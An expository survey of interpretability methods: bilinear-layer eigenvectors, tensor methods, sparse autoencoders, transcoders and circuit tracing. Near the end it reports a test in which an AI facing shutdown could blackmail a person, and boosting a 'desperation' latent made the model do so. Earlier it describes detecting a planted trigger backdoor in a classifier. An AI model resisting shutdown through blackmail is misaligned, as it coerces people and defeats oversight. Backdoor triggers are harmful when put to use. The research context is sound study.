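This is an exact feature expansion with no more features than inputs. Each feature is a squared projection, which measures how far x extends along one direction, regardless of sign.

The simplest case is f(x) = x₁x₂, from a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its interaction matrix is [0, ½; ½, 0]. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½). The eigenvalues are therefore +½ on the direction (1, 1)/√2 and −½ on the direction (1, −1)/√2, and

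x₁x₂ = ½·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

At x = (3, 2), this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6.

Any two bilinear layers that compute the same quadratic function have the same interaction matrix Q, though their tangent features can differ. For example, doubling w and halving v changes the gradients but not Q.

The eigenvectors are less well determined. The product x₁x₂ can also be written as a different sum of squared projections, ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂². Only the requirement that the directions be perpendicular rules this out, and which directions are perpendicular depends on the units. If we measure x₁ in units ten times as large, the two features become the squares of x₁/10 + x₂ and x₁/10 − x₂, up to scale. Pixels share a natural unit, so requiring perpendicular directions is reasonable for images, but it is harder to justify for the coordinates of a hidden layer.

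### Strokes and edges

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with a single bilinear layer on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They computed the interaction matrix for each class's score and displayed its eigenvectors as pictures.

For the digit 5, the patterns with the two largest positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal stroke at the top, in two different positions. The next two matched the bottom segment. Patterns with negative eigenvalues were harder to describe but generally matched signs that a digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be. For clothing, the main eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

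*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported that keeping only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The leading eigenvectors were also fairly stable across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues also tested a task whose rule was already known. The network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The trained network had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. Other researchers had worked out this rule from a conventional network, but they needed the dataset, a hint and several methods. The results are not directly comparable because the eigenvector method does not work on the conventional network. Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear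 one instead.

To test whether the eigenvectors affect predictions, they used them to design faint patterns that, when added to an image, should make the network classify it as a chosen digit. These patterns lowered accuracy more than shuffled versions did, and the errors shifted toward the chosen digit. The eigenvectors therefore capture something the network uses.

The names are less reliable, since they come from people looking at pictures. One eigenvector can also stand for two things, because squaring gives a pattern and its negative the same value. In the earlier paper, one eigenvector for the digit 1 combined 1s that slanted in different ways. The images that most strongly activated the leading eigenvector for 1 were 4s, and an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue probably cancelled the error. Someone who named the leading eigenvector from its picture alone would have missed this.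 The pictures were also readable only when random noise was added during training. Without it, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edges of the image, where digits rarely appear.

### Negation in a language model

The outputs of a layer deep inside a language model lack the obvious names that an image classifier's scores have, so Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from the features, or latents, of sparse autoencoders. They then used the interaction matrices to work out how a bilinear layer computes each output latent from the input latents.

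The main example comes from a six-layer model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories. One output latent is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It depends mainly on products of two kinds of input latent, one for negation and one for an expectation of negative words such as "bad", and neither kind has much effect alone.

This is the x₁x₂ case on a larger scale. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that a pure product would have. The product is easier to read here, as "negation and an expected negative word", than the eigenvectors, which mix the two inputs. The eigendecomposition shows that the computation is simple, but the names for the inputs come from the autoencoder.

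Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they also measured how well a few eigenvectors predict output latents in general. In three bilinear language models with 33 million to 335 million parameters, the average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector. With two, the correlation was above 0.75 for most latents, and a correlation of 0.75 accounts for 56% of the variance. They measured these correlations only on inputs where the latent was active.

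The result also depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. Training one 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Low correlations may therefore reflect an undertrained autoencoder rather than a complicated layer.

Eigenvectors in a language model can sometimes be interpreted without an autoencoder. The earlier paper examined what makes a one-layer model predict "swim" over other verbs. One eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals. The leading eigenvector responded to "love to", which is often followed by a verb, and also to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" can be the start of "swimsuit".

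### Why depth defeats a full listing

A second bilinear layer multiplies pairs of quadratic functions, so its outputs have degree four, and a third layer's outputs have degree eight. With a constant input, all lower degrees can appear too. For 100 inputs, the number of possible monomials grows as follows:

| Bilinear layers | Highest degree | Possible monomials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,598,126 |
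| 3 | 8 | about 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 16 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |

Nobody could read a list of 350 billion coefficients, even if every input had a name. The list is also highly redundant. Three layers of 100 neurons have only 60,600 weights, counting those for the constant, and these weights determine every coefficient of every output.

Repeating the eigendecomposition layer by layer has the same problem. Each eigenvector in the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before, and that direction has its own set of eigenvectors. In a network 300 dimensions wide, each output can have up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors with two layers and up to 27 million with three. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this for a two-layer digit classifier, where it was manageable because each digit typically had only one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. They do not expect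 it to work for large models without improvements.

### Keeping the polynomial in factors

Tensor methods leave the polynomial in factored form. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices, and the coefficients of a degree-eight polynomial fill a table with eight indices. The network's layers give this table as a combination of small tables, whose total size grows only in proportion to depth. We can answer many questions about the large table from the small ones, much as we can compute the kernel (x·z)⁴ without listing its features.

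*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find the important directions between layers. The algorithm first works forward, changing each layer's coordinates so that its outputs are on a common scale and compensating in the next layer. It then works backward, computing a Gram matrix for each layer. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how much each direction contributes to the whole polynomial, so we can discard directions with small eigenvalues.

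The algorithm was applied to a three-layer network that classifies photographed house numbers with about 85% accuracy. Discarding about 70% of the dimensions between layers did not reduce accuracy. Analysing the whole network gave effective dimensions of 2 to 13 at different points, while analysing each layer separately gave 83 to 230 and so would have missed this structure.

In the first two layers, interactions with the constant input made up about 90% of the interaction matrices by size, so those layers mostly computed ordinary weighted sums. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image almost linearly, where they found recognisable digits. The tracing worked because the network made little use of its depth, and they expect deeper networks with real multilayer interactions to be harder to interpret.

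The factored form can also be useful without naming any features. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two polynomial networks by the cosine similarity between their coefficient tables, which they compute layer by layer. Weight differences that don't change a network's function don't affect the result. In one test, they trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. This backdoor worked 96% of the time but barely affected how the network classified normal images.

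Each method's score is how much less similar saved versions of the network were across the change than within the periods before and after it. Comparing outputs on normal images gave 0.09. Comparing the polynomials gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the output for 9 alone. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger beforehand. The polynomial comparison thus found the affected output without using the trigger, but it did not identify the diamond as the feature responsible.

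### Attention as a power series

Language models also contain attention layers, which move information between words. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Its output for a token with query q is a weighted average of the values of that token and earlier ones. The weight of a token with key k is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors. This exponential is a kernel, and it has an infinite power series:

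exp(q·k/√d) = 1 + q·k/√d + (q·k)²/(2d) + (q·k)³/(6d√d) + …

*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) explains that the degree-n term of the series is an inner product of two lists of dⁿ features, each a product of n coordinates of the query or the key. Engineers are interested in the series mainly for speed. *Expanding Attention* (2026) shows that cutting the series off at a fixed degree lets a model keep running totals of the keys' features instead of comparing each new query with every earlier key.

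A short series approximates the exponential well only for scores near zero. The exponential gives a token with a score of −6 about 8,000 times less weight than one with a score of 3. *HLA* (2026) calculates that a series cut off after the fourth power instead gives the −6 token 1.9 times the weight of the other. For d = 64, even this poor approximation has 814,385 distinct features.

Random features give another finite approximation of exp(q·k). If r is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the average of exp(r·q − |q|²/2)·exp(r·k − |k|²/2) over r is exactly exp(q·k). Averaging over a finite number of draws of r gives an estimate that is always positive, but it takes many draws to be accurate when q and k have large magnitudes.

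These approximations do not supply named features, however accurate they are. Drawing new random directions changes the features but barely changes the attention weights. The power series has fixed monomials, but each is a product of coordinates, such as q₃q₇. In the basic form of attention, rotating all queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged, so the third and seventh coordinates have no special meaning.

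Bilinear attention replaces the exponential with a product of two scores, (q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂), so it has an exact finite expansion. Each score has degree two in the token vectors and the value has degree one, for a total of five. Adding a bilinear layer after the attention doubles the degree to ten. If we ignore normalisation, a transformer with 12 such pairs of layers is a polynomial of degree up to 10¹².

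### What would an exact expansion cost?

The main objection to this approach is that it does not apply to the models people use. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinearity, for which no such tensor exists. A polynomial can only approximate these layers, and only over a limited range. The two-room network, for example, computes the size of the temperature gap, |g|. The quadratic with the smallest average squared error for gaps between −1 and 1 is 3/16 + (15/16)g². It gives about 0.19 when the gap is 0 and 8.6 when the gap is 3.

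Supporters reply that models could switch to bilinear layers with little loss in performance. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) compared layers in models matched for size and computation. The bilinear version had a log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 1.648, better than ReLU's 1.677 and slightly worse than the 1.633 of the gated layer GEGLU. In Pearce and colleagues' small language models, SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models, needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear version's final loss. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished. The classifiers of Dooms and colleagues were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than comparable ReLU networks.

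Replacing attention as well is a bigger change. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Logan Riggs reports that language models with about 500 million parameters needed roughly 4% more data when both kinds of layer were bilinear. After allowing for differences in speed, parameter count and tuning, Riggs estimates that the true efficiency is between 15% worse and 10% better than with ordinary attention. Polynomial versions did much worse in smaller models, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention at that size. Riggs doubts that leading developers would adopt the design if it were, say, 50% less efficient at scale.

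The evidence suggests that bilinear layers slightly reduce performance in models of modest size. There is little evidence about the largest models, or about whether a developer would accept even a small loss in performance for an expansion that is still hard to read.

Converting an existing model to use bilinear layers might avoid training a new one from scratch. SwiGLU's nonlinearity is u·sigmoid(βu), usually with β = 1. At β = 0 it becomes u/2, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while training it on 400 million tokens, compared with 3 trillion in pretraining. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

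This shows that conversion is feasible, but the attention layers were still not polynomial. The converted model is also a different network, and it could reach a similar loss while computing its predictions differently. Researchers would have to show that conversion preserved the features before they could use the converted model's eigenvectors to learn about the original.

Some methods apply the algebra without changing the model, but they lose part of the expansion's appeal. *TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire ordinary transformer as a single linear operator, but the operator is different for each input. It can therefore hide much of the computation a reader wants to understand, as the coefficients in Domingos's path kernel can.

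*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) instead fits quadratic features to the activations of an existing language model, Qwen 3.5. These features describe the activations but not how the model's weights produce them. They are also not unique. When autoencoders differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity, their individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, while the spaces those features spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels.

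## How do sparse autoencoders turn activations into named features?

A sparse autoencoder approximates each of a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Unlike an exact polynomial expansion, it works on ordinary language models, but it relies on two hypotheses about how networks store information.

### More features than dimensions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and activations are roughly weighted sums of these directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues illustrate this with an image network in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). They added the network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activations for one picture of both. They found the same pattern in ten more examples, while adding the raw pixels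 did no better than chance.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using these nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that one active feature affects the readings of others.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions but stores three features, cat, car and tree, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

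v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Any two of these vectors have inner product −½. We read the features back by taking the inner product of the activation with each vector and applying ReLU.

| In the picture | Activation | Inner products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (½, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

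If the picture contains only a cat, ReLU removes the two negative values and the readout is perfect. If it contains a cat and a car, each of those two features reads as half its true strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty picture.

This kind of storage therefore works well only if features are sparse. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, 99% of the pictures with any features have exactly one. If each appears in half of pictures, that share falls to 43%.

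Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn to store features this way. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When they were mostly zero, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Networks without a ReLU at the output never did this. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the result extends to real networks. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition.

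### Training the autoencoder

If a layer does store sparse features in overlapping directions, we can try to recover them from its activations alone. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of latents z₁, …, zₘ, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c), ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training chooses the matrix E, the constants b and c, and the directions d₁, …, dₘ, which together make up the dictionary. The usual loss is

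|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the L1 penalty pushes latents toward zero. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions need a fixed length, or the penalty has to account for their length. Otherwise training could shrink every latent and lengthen its direction to match, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

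The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active. If an activation consists of one direction with strength 1, and the latent for that direction has value z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 instead of 1.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a method from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Their encoder is

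z = TopK(E(h − b)),

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Since k directly limits the number of active latents, the loss needs only the squared error. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, this version reconstructed activations better than the L1 version with the same number of active latents.

Both encoders are deliberately simple, which limits what they can recover. In the three-vector example, no ReLU encoder with one latent per feature can correctly read every feature on its own and every pair. To return 1 both for a cat alone and for a cat with a car, the cat latent must be unaffected by the car direction. The same argument applies to the tree direction. But those two directions span the whole plane, so the latent would have the same value for every activation.

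Slower algorithms that search for the best sparse combination can do better than a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network cannot access, since the network's layers, like the autoencoder, use weighted sums and simple nonlinearities.

### From latents to labels

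A trained autoencoder supplies numbers and directions, but no names. Researchers typically get from a model to named features in six steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record one layer's activation at each token.
2. Train the autoencoder, and set aside "dead" latents, which are almost never active.
3. For each remaining latent, collect passages on which it is active.
4. Ask a person or a language model to write a label that fits those passages.
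5. Use the label alone to predict the latent's values on new text, and compare them with the actual values.
6. Change the latent while the model is running, and check whether the output changes as the label suggests.

Bricken and colleagues note that many neurons seem to have a single meaning in the passages that activate them most strongly, but turn out to have several once weaker responses are included. For the third step, they therefore sampled passages evenly across the whole range of activation values.

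Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" covers these cases, so it has high recall, but it wrongly predicts activity on all other uses of "stop", so it has low precision. A test that mainly rewards recall would still give this label a good score. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

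### What sparsity adds to a kernel

A sparse autoencoder expands a layer's activations, whereas the kernel expansions in earlier sections describe a network's output. Except at the last hidden layer, the autoencoder's expansion doesn't explain what the network does after that layer. It also has a finite number of features and reconstructs the activations with some error, while a kernel can represent an infinite list of features exactly.

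The autoencoder's L1 penalty favours some axes over others. The latents (1, 0) have a penalty of λ. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both descriptions give the same Gram matrix, but the penalty is lower for the one with a single active latent.

The latents have a different kernel from the activations, so they are more than a rotation of them. In the three-vector example, the activations for a cat and a car have an inner product of −½, but their ideal latents, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have an inner product of 0. The autoencoder is meant to remove the overlap that superposition created. Principal component analysis cannot do this, because the directions it finds are all perpendicular and cannot outnumber the layer's dimensions.

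Sparsity makes the description of an activation unique only under certain conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition: a description with at most s active features is unique if every set of 2s directions in the dictionary is linearly independent. In the plane, any two of the three vectors are linearly independent, so a description with one active feature is unique. Uniqueness fails with two active features. Because v₁ + v₂ = −v₃, the activation for "cat and car" could also mean "minus one tree". Requiring latents to be non-negative, as ReLU does, rules out the second reading.

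That condition applies when the dictionary is already known, but an autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary's directions, which is harder. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study when separate training runs should find nearly the same directions and latents, apart from their order and signs. For this to happen, reconstruction must be accurate, directions that occur together must be distinct enough, and features must appear in varied combinations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always appear together.

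When these conditions hold, the features can vary only in order and sign, which hardly matters for naming, whereas a kernel allows infinitely many rotations. In practice, though, separate training runs often find different features. Good sparsity and reconstruction scores don't guarantee that the features are meaningful, either. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent, which would be perfectly sparse and accurate but reveal no structure.

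### Evidence from three early dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and focused on one of them, with 4,096 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

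All three studies support the claim that activations can be rewritten, at least approximately, as feature expansions. In the one-layer model, replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. About 65% of the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead, compared with 7% in OpenAI's.

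The size of the remaining error depends heavily on how we measure it. OpenAI's dictionary scored 98.2% on a measure like the one behind the 79% above. But the baseline was GPT-4 with the layer's activations set to zero, which damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. They found that it was only 10% of what GPT-4's pretraining had used.

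The best early evidence that latents can be named comes from a comparison by Bricken and colleagues. One of them scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which, on how confident and specific the explanation was and how well it fitted the examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also asked a language model to use each latent's or neuron's label to pick the words it makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

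Some of these names could reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. It still found many latents for single words, but the researchers could not make much sense of the others. Latents that respond to a single word are therefore weak evidence of learning, like the block of eigenvectors that Lin found in an untrained network, while more complex latents are better evidence.

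Named features also do not cover every concept a model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Concepts that were rare in the training text were less likely to have their own latent.

To show that a model uses a latent, researchers have to intervene on it. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the prompt was a list of numbers, holding the latent at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic script. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, without information about their effects, so these results are an independent check on the label.

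Templeton and colleagues ran similar tests on a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for programming errors made the model invent an error message for correct code. Pushing the same latent far below zero made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the error were not there.

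Some of these interventions are stronger evidence than others that the model uses the named features. Setting an active latent to zero tests its role on ordinary text. Multiplying a latent by ten takes the model well outside its normal range, so the result shows more about what the direction can do than about what it usually does. The researchers also selected these latents because they were easy to interpret.

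### Expanding a layer's computation

An autoencoder shows a layer's contents but not how the model computed them. Language models alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which are layers of neurons applied to each token separately. A latent after an MLP layer may depend on thousands of neurons, and its connections to the latents before the layer can differ between inputs.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this by training a wider, sparser copy of the MLP layer. This copy, a transcoder, has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output. If the input is x, its loss is

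|MLP(x) − T(x)|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ),

where T(x) = a + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ and each latent is zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ). A transcoder is thus a feature expansion of one layer's function, which makes it more like a kernel expansion than an autoencoder is.

It also makes connections between layers easy to calculate. If we ignore attention, latent i in one layer contributes zᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ) to the input of latent j in a later one. If dᵢ = (1, 0) and eⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), the connection is 0.6, so a latent with value 2 contributes 1.2. Once the transcoders are trained, the connection stays at 0.6 while the latent's value changes with the text.

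Sometimes these fixed connections are enough to suggest a name. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's. This supports the claim that transcoder latents can be named, and it suggests that describing the computation makes latents little or no harder to interpret.

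### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extend transcoders to a whole model. Each latent in their cross-layer transcoder reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. They trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
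|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When transcoders replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test fairly demanding by keeping only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This supports the claim that the MLP layers can be rewritten as features, but only roughly.

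To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention weights fixed. The rewritten model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it does so by construction, and the error terms have no names. The input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph, remove the unimportant ones and group similar latents by hand.

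*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used such graphs to investigate how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

They tested this by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents, and the model output other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California, which they had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". A label assigned on one prompt correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on another, which supports both naming and use. *ADAG* (2026) cites a study that found a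 very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model can choose a rhyme in advance. While writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it activated latents for "rabbit" before starting the second line. Changing these latents at the line break, but not elsewhere, changed the last word of the poem. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

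Interventions sometimes agree only partly with the graph. To compute 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work out the approximate size of the sum separately from its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

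Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically in the 18-layer model. For pairs of latents, they compared the influence shown in the graph with the effect of removing the earlier latent in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good but imperfect guide to what the model uses. When they made the same change to the rewritten model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

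A cross-layer transcoder may skip steps that the model takes. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder at each layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that sparsity penalties can lead transcoders to replace a chain of steps with several single-step paths.

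Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire's transcoder, with 589,824 latents, matched the model's next token 59% of the time, and the researchers could label latents related to larger numbers. But unlike the known neurons, some of these latents promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year. The study therefore supports rewriting and naming more than the claim that the model computes with these latents. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, the method recovered 82–89% of the original performance of ESM2, a model of protein sequences, which also supports rewriting.

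Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the case studies they published are from those successes. The case studies show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some named features in particular computations, but they don't show that most of its computation can be described this way.

### Which latents change behaviour?

Even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of them about syntax or individual words, so anyone using latents to audit a model has to choose which to examine. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports shortening the list by averaging activations over one speaker's turn and training an autoencoder on the averages. In tests on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, another language model preferred the new latents to those of an ordinary autoencoder as a description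 of the whole turn 77% of the time. The new latents were less useful for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary ones. These results are evidence about naming, since neither test measured whether the latents affect the model's answers.

Choosing latents by when they are active can miss the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that researchers usually look for latents that correlate with a behaviour and then use them to change it, and that a stronger correlation does not necessarily mean a larger effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites studies in which the effect of steering varied by prompt and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

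Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) gives an example of a label that was too broad to distinguish two latents. When asked for the colour of grass, a model activated two latents that both seemed to represent green. They responded to similar passages and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent was connected to later latents for colour codes in web design. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this latent changed the answer to the code for blue. The model uses the two latents for different tasks, which the label "green" didn't capture.

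The researchers then tested whether these connections help predict which latents steer a model. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. A score of 0 means that the right latent always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the passages that activated each latent most strongly, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each latent promotes and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but labels based on top passages were a poor guide to which latent would change the answer.

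Anthropic also applied the method to several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has evidence of an affair that it could use to blackmail the person responsible. The model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the latents had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that latent led the model to blackmail when the researchers increased it. The experiment shows that this latent can cause blackmail, but not that it plays that role without intervention, since the model normally refuses.

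## Do sparse autoencoders find the network's own features?

Circuit tracing shows that a model can use some of the latents an autoencoder finds. Some researchers have hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which might let them verify, for example, that the model will never lie. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that this hope assumes there is a single correct way to decompose a network into features. They tested that assumption by training the same autoencoder more than once.

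### Two runs, two dictionaries

A number called the seed determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the seed differed.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents qualified. When they trained seven more autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still appeared in none of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a larger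 model, shared only 30%.

The threshold is fairly lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. However, the result depends on the type of autoencoder. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training also increased agreement, but adding latents, the usual remedy for missing features, reduced it.

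Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but not all. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted the latent's activity. The latent's partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10, so anyone who had trained only the second autoencoder would have missed it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked how much the unshared latents matter. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because the model was different, the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost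 none.

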